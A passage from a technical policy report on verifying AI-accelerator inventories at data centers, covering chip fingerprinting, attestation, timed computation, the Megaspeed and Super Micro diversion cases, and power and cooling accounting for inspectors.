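As in ordinary counting, smaller violations take more checks to detect. For 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates 60 checks a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He also warns that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a joint run. He therefore proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock, and thinks an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could manage this for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more.

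Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because fingerprints from the permitted part of a run don't prove a violation. The fingerprinting software would also need security features that many existing chips lack. The serial-number check and the arithmetic are the useful parts for an inspectorate that has to work with today's hardware. Both require a full list of who owns which chips. Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, would build that list by tracking chips from the factory.

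### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It bought more than 136,000 GPUs from 2023 onward, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, installs its own servers in rented data centers. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. The case is the best public test so far of how well site visits work for counting chips, because several parties went to look for Megaspeed's.

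The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June, American agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The department was right to request sales records before the visit. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed these steps in a joint statement in November 2026, but gave no count of Megaspeed's GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has not said how many GPUs it owns or what the Americans examined.

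Nvidia made its own visits, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's figures with trade records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the comparison showed Nvidia had undercounted by 50,000 when it told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners.

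No sample drawn from the list can reveal an error of that kind. If the reported total of 136,000 is right and covers the same purchases, Nvidia's list would have held about 86,000 chips. Its staff could have checked 300 or 30,000 of those and found every one in place, but the other 50,000 had no chance of being selected. The visits may therefore have missed more than a third of the stock, even if the findings were accurate for every room the staff entered.

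In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips it found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warehouses accounted for all 50,000. It is also unclear whether Nvidia compared serial numbers with those from its earlier visits, which it would have to do to rule out counting moved chips twice. Stanciuc adds that Nvidia had given Washington the names of eight data-center operators whose sites it had checked, and that two of them denied holding any Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg. A dated record of each visit, with the address and the serial numbers read, would probably have resolved it.

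Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's general counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Huang could not recall the date. MeriTalk reports that, according to the government's statement, Nvidia added Megaspeed to its no-sell list in June 2025. If this apparent refusal led to the listing, it happened five months before Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was in place. Under a proper inspection system, inspectors would have reported the boxes as unverified.

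Deliveries also continued after the block. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records. Using shipping records, The New York Times found that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached the Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The two figures probably cover many of the same shipments. Nvidia has said the Commerce Department allowed it to keep sending replacement parts, but repairs can't explain a delivery of this size. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45 percent, a fleet of 136,000 GPUs would need only about 600 new ones a year. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued, though server makers may already have had the chips in stock when it imposed the block.

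Megaspeed treated the visits as proof of its innocence. In December 2025 it said that inspections by US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The Malaysian ministry rejected this reading on 13 November 2026, saying that any visits it made were part of its regular monitoring of the industry and did not mean it had cleared a company. It said it was working with customs officers to find out whether chips had left the country. A routine visit can't establish that unless it reconciles imports, exports and stock, so inspectorates would do well to state in every report which parts of the ledger they tested.

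As of early December 2026, no government had publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. The United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that a diversion took place. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. According to Business Today, the company has said Singapore's investigation ended without action against it, but Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 12 November that the investigation was still open.

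Press investigations have added to the suspicion but have not resolved it. The Shanghai data center that housed the GB300 rack has ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Reuters obtained 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements worth $13.3 billion. The documents do not show that equipment went to China illegally, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia*.

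Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count may get harder if it takes long. One landlord, DayOne, is moving to end a contract under which Speedmatrix leases 18 megawatts, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At the example site's power per rack, that would supply about 9,300 accelerators, and the ledger would need a new address for each. Even a perfect census would show only what Megaspeed holds at the time of the count. To learn whether chips are missing, investigators would have to compare that with every delivery from Nvidia and its partners, including the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's first tally reportedly left out.

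## Confirming what each accelerator is

When inspectors count accelerators, they assume that a device with the right serial number is the one in the ledger. But it is easy to copy a serial number onto another device, as smugglers allegedly did with dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Scher and Thiergart judge that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary. Inspectors therefore need stronger evidence of identity for the accelerators they sample.

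The table lists the available checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The times for the timed computation and the fingerprint come from published trials, and the other times are estimates.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Access and time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | someone attached the right number | open tray; seconds | copied label |
| Serial number reported by software | the software returns the right number | a login; seconds | altered software can return any number |
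| Signed attestation | a device holding that chip's secret key responded | possibly a restart; minutes | stolen key, relay or dishonest maker |
| Timed computation | hardware at least as fast as the declared model did the work | sole use of the chip; half a second, plus up to two minutes to check the answer | relay, or a faster chip running slowly |
| Fingerprint from manufacturing variation | the chip is the one registered earlier | sole use of the chip; about 3 seconds a run | imitation, or changes as the chip ages |
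| Weight, X-ray or opening | the right parts are inside | removal of the tray; minutes to weeks | ballast, or one chip design sold as two models |

The first two checks are still worth doing, because a mismatch between the label and the software often means a technician swapped two trays and forgot to record it. A timed computation ranks above attestation because it does not depend on a secret that someone could steal, but it cannot tell two accelerators of the same model apart.

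### How a key and a challenge prove identity

Attestation relies on a secret that should never leave the chip. When Nvidia makes an H100, it fuses a private key, a long secret number, into the silicon, as Ansari describes. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature made with the private key. The maker also signs a certificate that ties the public key to the chip, and Nvidia runs a public online service that supplies the certificates. Inspectors could download them before the visit and carry them on their offline computer. In the hall, the exchange has five steps:

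1. The inspectors' computer draws a large random number, called the challenge, and sends it to the accelerator.
2. A security processor in the accelerator measures the firmware and settings by computing short codes that change if anyone alters them.
3. The processor signs the challenge and the measurements with the private key and returns the result.
4. The inspectors' computer checks the signature with the chip's public key, and the certificate with the maker's.
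5. The computer compares the measurements with the values for approved firmware, and the chip's identity with the ledger.

A toy example shows how an inspector can check a chip's signature without knowing its private key. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the challenge is 2. The chip raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 29, as its signature. The inspector raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the original challenge. Anyone could work out the private key from a public key this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with the much larger numbers in real keys.

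The challenge must be new on every visit because an operator can store a signature and reuse it. If inspectors always sent the same challenge, the operator could record one response, sell the accelerator and play the recording back. A predictable challenge, such as the date, would be almost as bad, since the operator could have the chip sign a year's worth of dates before selling it. Inspectors should generate each challenge at random, on the spot, with their own equipment.

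Attestation shows the chip's state only at the moment of the exchange. Nvidia describes it as typically a one-time event when a workload starts, so inspectors should request a new response rather than accept a report stored earlier that day.

A genuine, untampered accelerator can also fail attestation. On some Hopper-generation GPUs, which include the H100, a repair permanently switches off faulty memory channels. Nvidia warns that this changes the measurements and can cause attestation to fail with certain driver versions. Inspectors should check the repair record before they report a fake.

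### Ruling out a relay

A correct signature shows that the chip responded, but not where the chip is. An operator who had moved an accelerator abroad could leave a cheap device in its tray to forward the challenge to the chip and return its response.

The simplest on-site remedy is to disconnect the rack from the outside before sending the challenge. Pulling the network cables may not be enough, because a response is short enough to send by hidden radio. Inspectors could check for transmissions with a radio receiver or block them with a conductive tent over the rack. The 72 accelerators could still reach one another through the rack's internal links, so a dummy in one tray might relay a response from a real chip in another. Challenging all 72 positions and requiring 72 different valid identities would make such relaying useless.

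From a distance, inspectors have to rely on timing. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a response that arrives one millisecond after the challenge is sent came from no more than 100 km away. The operator can delay the response but cannot make the signal travel faster. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used 168 measuring points around the world to place a rented Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center.

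That accuracy helps show which country a chip is in, but it cannot distinguish the hall from a nearby warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using timing as a cheap first screen, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Disconnection is the better test for a team already in the building.

### How strong attestation is today

Attestation works on the accelerators that large sites now buy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that verifies the processor and GPU together. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the chain of signatures passes. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a single Blackwell GPU follows the same steps as a Hopper GPU, so the same inspection software should work for both. Ansari, citing an earlier study, says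 Nvidia's protected mode does not yet support work across several GPUs. By June 2026, however, Intel (2026) listed multi-GPU attestation for the H100 in its own verification service. An inspectorate that did not want to rely on Nvidia's servers could use such a service or build its own.

It is much less certain that attestation can withstand a determined owner. Cloud customers use it mainly to protect themselves from other software on a rented machine, but a state under inspection could keep the chip in its own laboratory indefinitely. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia's system is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, who might be able to extract the keys. Scher and Thiergart also think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

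Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 about current and next-generation AI chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken security features in commercial processors, sometimes on small budgets. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's protected-computing and related technologies. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often favoured a separate part of the chip devoted only to security, which Nvidia's GPUs lack. Manufacturers can't repair most hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. They allow that existing protections might be good enough.

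The harm from a stolen key depends on how the thief got it. If each theft requires laboratory work on one chip, an operator who wants to remove 1,008 accelerators from the example site has to repeat that work 1,008 times. Few smugglers would do this, though a state might. A flaw that let software read the keys would be far worse, because the operator could copy every key in the building. Tamper-evident enclosures would help against laboratory work but not against software. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and the kind a treaty would need substantial but narrowing. For now, attestation seems good enough to catch a dishonest reseller, but inspectors facing a hostile state should use other checks as well.

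### Timed computation

In a timed computation, the inspector sends a fresh challenge and a program that the declared accelerator model can finish by a deadline only by running at full speed. According to *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), the earlier systems Pioneer and SWATT used this idea to detect altered software. Their programs read memory in an unpredictable order while computing a checksum, a number that depends on everything they read.

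In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) built a version for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. Their program occupies all 108 of the chip's processing units and uses the fast storage inside them, so any extra work slows it down. The program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds. They then added one useless instruction to a loop that the program repeats 100,000 times. The fastest run with the added instruction took 0.4966 seconds and missed the deadline. About one honest run in 200 would miss it too, so a single late answer is a reason to repeat the test.

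Ivanov and colleagues wanted to show that nobody had altered the program, and they assumed that the verifier already knew the exact GPU model. Inspectors would instead have to supply the program and infer the chip's speed from the result. A pass would establish only a minimum speed. A device with a stolen key and a weak processor would fail, but a faster accelerator could pass by waiting before it answered. Several weaker chips might also pass by sharing the work, which is another reason to disconnect the rack and occupy all its accelerators at once.

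Inspectors also need the correct answer for comparison. Ivanov and colleagues recomputed it on an ordinary processor, which took 22 seconds on an AMD machine and 102 seconds on an Intel one. Inspectors could instead compute the answers before the visit on a trusted accelerator of the same model and keep the challenges secret. Each new accelerator model would need its own carefully tuned program, which Ivanov and colleagues found hard to write without Nvidia's help because the company keeps many hardware details private.

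### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Chips built from the same design always differ slightly in the speed of their wires and transistors, in ways the factory does not control. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into an identifier. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small speed differences among a GPU's processing units to tell otherwise identical devices apart.

Average speed is not enough to identify a chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40 GPUs by measuring how long each processing unit took to fetch data from a shared memory. The averages were nearly the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units differed enough for a classifier to separate the two GPUs every time.

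Tee and Happel tested a larger group of 24 Nvidia H200s. The processing units on each chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, which gives each chip a fingerprint. The inspector supplies a random starting number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race and therefore the fingerprint, so an operator can't reuse an old recording. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

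If the single-run error rate held at the example site, 300 checks would produce three or four false mismatches. Running each check twice would produce fewer, but the trial was so small that the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature, or whether a fast simulation could imitate a chip. Timing is also a difficulty, because a 1 percent variation in a 2.9-second run would be long enough to hide a relay to a chip 2,900 km away (arithmetic).

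Inspectors also need to record the fingerprints while they still trust the chips, ideally at the factory or on a first visit. Tee and Happel used eight recorded runs for each seed. Twenty seeds, enough for ten visits at two seeds each, would take about eight minutes per accelerator, and all the accelerators could run at once. Because the fingerprints don't depend on a stored key, collecting them now seems worth this small amount of time, even though the method isn't yet good enough to support an accusation.

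### Looking inside

Weighing a tray takes a minute and can reveal an empty case, but ballast can make up the missing weight. An X-ray shows the size and layout of the silicon, which is much harder to fake. For instance, the B200 contains two large pieces of silicon joined together, so a package with only one could not be a B200. Metal cooling plates get in the way of the beam, so technicians may have to remove them first. Inspectors would compare each image with an image of a reference unit they had bought independently.

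To find a hidden change in the circuits, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by dismantling a separate copy of the chip for each layer, which could use up 100 chips, or by examining only the parts that matter. Both methods destroy the chips inspected, so inspectors can use them on very few chips.

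### When the chip is the wrong type

An accelerator can have a valid identity and still be more powerful than its owner declared. If 10,000 accelerators at the example site were twice as fast as declared, the count would be correct, but the site would have an extra 10^19 FLOP per second, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. Baker therefore outlines an agreement in which states report technical specifications as well as locations and unique identifiers.

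A speed test is weak evidence because the operator wants the chip to look slow. The layout of the chip's memory is harder to disguise. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each processing unit took to reach different parts of memory on three rented GPUs. The 132 active units of an H200 split into two groups of 66, and the 148 of a B200 into two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 clock cycles between the halves. The older V100 showed no such split. A B200 declared as an H200 should be detectable this way, provided the inspectors control the measurement software.

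Memory layout may not distinguish chip models that use the same silicon. The H800 and H20, for example, are versions of the H100 with reduced capabilities that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia's software release notes list separate firmware versions for the H20 and the H800, and shared versions for the H100 and H200. Attestation would show which firmware a chip had loaded, so inspectors could notice an H20 running the wrong version. Inspectors should also find out whether each capability limit is permanently set in the hardware or is in firmware, which an operator might change after the inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 appears to block firmware downgrades, but they doubt this would stop a state.

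Attestation has a deeper problem if the chip's maker belongs to the inspected state. A Chinese company such as Huawei could certify chips that do not exist or understate the speed of real ones, and American inspectors would have no independent certificate to check. Chinese inspectors at an American site full of Nvidia chips would have the same problem. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such chips with known ones for a rough estimate of speed, and scanning samples for a precise one. The scan gives the number of arithmetic units, and a separate measurement gives the clock speed. The A100, for example, has 108 processing units with 64 arithmetic units each. If each arithmetic unit performs two operations per cycle at 1.41 billion cycles per second, the chip performs 1.95 × 10^13 operations per second, not counting the specialised units that do most AI work.

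Scanning would not establish who controls the keys. The two sides would also have to supervise how the factory creates the keys and end the maker's power to approve new firmware on its own. Until then, inspectors should trust attestation by a domestic chip little more than a serial number reported by software.

### Checking the 300 sampled accelerators

For the example site's sample of 300 accelerators in 300 different racks, inspectors could attest all 300, run a timed computation on 60 and physically examine six. They would draw the 60 and the six at random and keep each choice secret until they had finished attestation in that rack. Otherwise the operator could put its best chips in the racks chosen for the harder tests.

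At each rack, the team reads the sampled accelerator's label, disconnects the rack and boots it from the inspectors' own software. The team challenges all 72 accelerators together and checks that the sampled one's label, reported serial number and certificate agree. If the rack is due for a timed test, all 72 run the program at once, each with a different challenge, and the team checks the sampled accelerator's answer. If inspectors recorded fingerprints on an earlier visit, the team can compare those too. For the six physical examinations, technicians remove the tray, weigh it and X-ray the accelerator. A laboratory might dismantle one or two of the accelerators.

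If each rack takes 20 minutes, the work adds up to 100 team-hours, or two and a half eight-hour days for five teams. The site would lose about 0.3 percent of one day's capacity. The disruption could be larger, because a training run spread over many racks may stop when one of them drops out. The operator would need time to save the run's progress, but it shouldn't learn which rack is next until the team is standing in front of it.

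The table shows the chance of finding at least one fake with each check, assuming the fakes are scattered at random and every fake examined is identified.

| Check | Accelerators | 1 percent are fake | 10 percent are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 300 | 95% | almost 100% |
| Timed computation | 60 | 45% | 99.8% |
| Physical examination | 6 | 6% | 47% |

For a reader who believes the operator has stolen the keys, the top row doesn't count, and the timed test has a less than even chance of exposing a 1 percent fraud. Running the timed test on all 300 would restore the 95 percent chance. Checking the extra 240 answers would take just under seven hours on the slower processor that Ivanov and colleagues used, but inspectors could avoid most of the wait by preparing the answers beforehand. Physical examination does not scale up this way, so a state that fears a dishonest chipmaker would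 do better to examine samples at the factory.

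## Checking power and cooling against the declared hardware

Testing 300 accelerators leaves 100,500 unexamined. Inspectors can check those indirectly, because every working accelerator draws electricity and gives off heat. They compare the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site draws, a method called power accounting.

To work out the expected draw, inspectors take each type of equipment and multiply the number of units by the rated power and by the load, which is the share of rated power in use. They add up the results, then add the power for cooling and the losses in transformers, batteries and power supplies:

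expected draw = sum of (number × rated power × load) + cooling + conversion losses

The table applies this to the example site with every rack at full load.

| Part of the site | Basis | Expected draw |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator racks | 1,400 × 0.14 MW | 196 MW |
| Storage, ordinary servers and network equipment | assumption | 6 MW |
| Cooling | assumed 10 percent of the 202 MW above | about 20 MW |
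| Conversion losses | assumed 4 percent of the same 202 MW | about 8 MW |
| Whole site | arithmetic | about 230 MW |

### Where to put the meters

A meter at the grid connection covers everything the grid supplies, including rooms missing from the floor plan, but it doesn't separate the racks' power use from the rest of the building's. Suppose cooling takes 6 percent of the computers' power on a cold night and 14 percent on a hot afternoon. The grid reading would vary by about 16 MW with the weather, which is as much as 115 racks draw. A monthly utility bill is even worse, because a hall that stood idle for two weeks could offset an undeclared hall that ran during those weeks.

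The bill also leaves out electricity generated on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an operator can hide consumption fairly easily by generating power off the grid, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make this look normal. On-site inspectors can meter the generators and check fuel deliveries. At 40 percent efficiency, diesel generators supplying 9.8 MW would burn about 59,000 litres a day, or roughly two road tankers' worth (arithmetic). A gas pipe would be less conspicuous, so inspectors should trace every gas pipe.

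Power readings at the racks are especially useful because inspectors can compare each rack with its neighbours. If all the racks in a row are doing the same work, a rack with a tray of four dummy accelerators will draw about 7.8 kilowatts, or 5.6 percent, less than the others. Inspectors can conveniently check this during the timed computation, when all 72 accelerators in the rack are already running at full speed. They would only have to repeat the program for a minute or so to get a steady reading. Averages over a minute are enough, and they should worry the host less than rapid readings, whose patterns can hint at the kind of workload.

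Meters at the transformers between the grid and the racks help inspectors find undeclared equipment. The power leaving a transformer should equal the sum of the rack readings below it, the power drawn by other declared equipment, and a small, predictable loss. If it doesn't, something else is connected.

### What a 5 percent error can hide

A 5 percent error on 196 MW is 9.8 MW, enough to power 70 racks, or 5,040 accelerators. The same percentage error is less serious on a smaller circuit. The table assumes that the example site's racks are divided among 20 halls of 70 racks each.

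| Circuit | Expected draw of the racks | A 5 percent error equals | A 1 percent error equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racks | 196 MW | 5,040 accelerators | 1,008 accelerators |
| One hall | 9.8 MW | 252 accelerators | about 50 accelerators |
| One rack | 0.14 MW | about 4 accelerators | less than 1 accelerator |

Measuring each hall separately does not automatically shrink the total error. An operator who knew that the hall meters could be off by 5 percent might put three undeclared racks in each of the 20 halls, 60 in all, and stay within the margin in every one. Whether inspectors would notice depends on the kind of error. If each meter is typically off by 5 percent in its own random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 2.2 MW, or the power drawn by 16 racks. The 60 extra racks would add 8.4 MW, which would be obvious in the total.

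A faulty instrument used to calibrate all 20 meters could make them all read 5 percent low, and these errors would not cancel in the total. Inspectors should test a random selection of the site's meters against their own instruments. Calibration is also where a dishonest host would most like to interfere, because one false reference could hide 70 racks.

### The heat as a second estimate

Because nearly all of a rack's electricity becomes heat, inspectors can make a second estimate of a liquid-cooled rack's draw from its coolant:

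heat removed = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of the coolant by one degree, which for water is about 4.19 kilojoules. Suppose the team clamps an ultrasonic meter to a rack's pipe and measures a flow of 3.2 kilograms of water per second. If the water enters at 30.0°C and leaves at 40.4°C, it carries away 3.2 × 4.19 × 10.4, or about 139 kilowatts, which is close to the 140 kilowatts a rack should draw.

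If one thermometer reads 0.1°C high and the other 0.1°C low, the measured heat is off by about 2 percent when the water warms by 10°C, and by about 4 percent when it warms by only 5°C. Many cooling systems use water mixed with antifreeze, which carries a few percent less heat per litre, so the team should take a sample rather than assume it is pure water. Fans may also carry part of a rack's heat into the hall's air, but measuring the building's main cooling loop captures that heat too if the hall's air coolers feed into the loop.

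Heat is therefore a somewhat rougher measure than electricity, but it is useful because an operator would have to falsify both consistently. To hide 70 running racks, the operator would have to understate the electricity by 9.8 MW and also either get 9.8 MW of heat out of the building unnoticed or make the flow meters and thermometers read low by a matching amount as the load changed. If the operator secretly wired the racks in ahead of the power meter but cooled them from the main loop, inspectors would measure more heat coming out than electricity going in, which is impossible.

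| Result over several steady hours | What inspectors should look for |
|---|---|
| More heat than metered electricity | a power supply that bypasses the meter |
| More metered electricity than heat | a second cooling route, charging batteries, or a cable to another building |
| The two agree but exceed the expected draw | undeclared equipment, or a more powerful model than declared |
| The two agree but fall short of it | missing, idle or weaker equipment |

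A faulty sensor could cause either kind of mismatch, so the team should repeat the measurement with a second instrument before going further. Even if all three figures agreed, that would not prove that accelerators are using the power, because heaters or other artificial loads could be drawing it in place of missing chips.

### Why power readings cannot count chips

Tom's Hardware has correctly argued, as The Vanguard USA recounts, that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators at a facility from its power consumption alone. Varying load causes the largest uncertainty. If an idle rack at the example site draws 40 kilowatts and a busy one draws 140, a reading of 126 MW could mean that the site has only 900 racks, all at full load, or that it has all 1,400, each busy half the time, a difference of 36,000 accelerators.

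Mixed chip generations add to the problem, since an operator could swap ten B200s for 14 older H100s and change their combined draw by only 2 percent. The 6 MW assumed for storage, ordinary servers and network equipment is another source of error. If that figure were off by a third, the difference would equal the draw of about 14 accelerator racks.

Power measurements taken from outside the site are even less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, probably an undercount, so a load of that size doesn't show that a building is an AI site. Their estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. A single rack at the example site would be in that size range, as would hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses with similarly steady loads. *How to Catch a GPU* treats power monitoring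 as a complement to satellite and aerial surveillance, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power.

Inspectors at a declared site have an easier task than the one Tom's Hardware describes, because they already have a figure of 1,400 racks and only need to check whether the readings are consistent with it. They can also remove much of the uncertainty by asking the operator to run a hall at full load for a few minutes, or switch it off, while they watch the meter. The example site would lose 0.03 percent of a day's capacity to a ten-minute full-load test of one hall, though it could lose more restarting interrupted work.

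### Showing that a site is too small

Inspectors can draw a firmer conclusion from power accounting when the site's equipment could not support what the operator declared. Transformers, cooling plant and rack positions have limits, and inspectors can read most of these limits from nameplates and drawings without knowing how busy the computers are. If the transformers feeding the example site's racks could deliver only 150 MW, no more than 1,071 racks could run at full load, and the operator would have to explain the other 329.

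Some of this evidence is available before a visit. Scher and colleagues note that very large data centers need special electrical infrastructure, such as large transmission lines, and think it unlikely that buried lines supply any large data center at present. Supply contracts also help. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers will pay for capacity they reserve but don't use, so one that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW will be billed for the rest. The reservation and consumption figures would show how much power the site could take from the grid and how much it took. A site with 100 MW from the grid and no generators could run less than half of the example site's racks at full load.

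A shortage of power shows that the declared use is impossible, but the chips could still be on site, stored in boxes or sitting in racks that are switched off. For a planned installation, the shortage is reason enough to withhold the chips until the operator explains it.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted eight people over the alleged resale to China of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 GPUs, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The trading company Flying Tiger had ordered 130 servers, supposedly to install them in space rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-center company. For an order of that size, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site. The prosecutors allege that the defendants knew Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers and concealed this.

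The inspection took place on 10 September 2025. According to the indictment, as reported in UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, Flying Tiger passed off a price quotation as its lease, and the area it claimed to rent could not support 130 of the servers. Several of the alleged conspirators joined the visit, and prosecutors say the Nvidia staff who knew nothing of the scheme left believing that the site met the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* gives a different account, based on a DigiTimes report, in which the inspectors found a working site that lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for the order, and nobody raised the problem.

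In both versions, Super Micro agreed to supply all 130 servers, and 74 of them reached customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026). Customs officers, not site inspectors, stopped the other 56.

The visitors needed only a short calculation. If each server draws about 15 kilowatts (an assumption), 130 of them need nearly 2 MW before cooling, about as much as 14 racks at the example site. An inspector could have asked Chief Telecom for the lease and the rating of the feed to the rented area, subtracted the power used by other equipment there, and divided the remainder by 15 kilowatts to estimate how many servers the feed could power. The relevant feed is the one to the tenant's own area, because other tenants may have a claim on any spare power elsewhere in the building.

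Someone with no stake in the sale should do that calculation. The companies' rules called for both sales staff and technicians to take part in these inspections. UDN reports that two Super Micro managers earned bonuses of more than NT$1 million and NT$2 million for completing the orders.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The Chief Telecom manager denied the charge at a preparatory hearing. He compared his company to a landlord and said that customers in the industry often move their servers, according to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*. Nvidia said its own investigation found no sign that its employees knew of the alleged diversion. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

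### What a year of energy records limits

A meter reading during a visit covers only a few hours, but a year of readings sets an upper limit on how much computation the site could have done. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating total operations by recording the chips' power draw over time and multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy.

By calculation, the example site's accelerators perform about 1.85 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so a full year's output of 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.72 billion kilowatt-hours. If the records showed 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, the site could have performed at most 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, still enough for more than 200 training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

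A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 5.4 million kilowatt-hours. A meter that read 1 percent low over the year would miss 17 million kilowatt-hours, enough for three such runs. Energy records therefore cannot rule out a run of this size at a busy site, even if inspectors know how much energy every declared job used.

The efficiency figure is also uncertain. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip uses power to move data as well as to do arithmetic, that it loses some through leakage, and that its efficiency has a complex relationship with its power draw and other properties. Inspectors would need to know the chip's temperature, cooling and wear, among other things. They could avoid some of this complexity by metering only the AI chips. To get a ceiling that an operator couldn't exceed, they would also have to assume the most efficient computation the chip can do. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes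 less energy per operation, and if it doubled the FLOP per kilowatt-hour, the ceiling for the full-load year would rise to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The ceiling is far more useful for a site that has used little electricity. Suppose the operator says construction delays kept the accelerators off for nearly the whole year, and the records show 1 million kilowatt-hours. Even at the doubled efficiency, that much electricity would allow only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the site could not have completed a run of 10^25 FLOP.

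Racks that are idle but still switched on are harder to confirm as unused. At 40 kilowatts each, the 70 racks in one hall would use about 24.5 million kilowatt-hours a year without doing any work. Twenty racks running at full load all year, with the other 50 switched off, would use the same amount and could complete four runs of 10^25 FLOP. Hourly readings for each rack would distinguish these two cases, and an operator who wants credit for unused racks can make the record clearer by cutting their power at the breaker.

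## Reading the network to judge what the site could train

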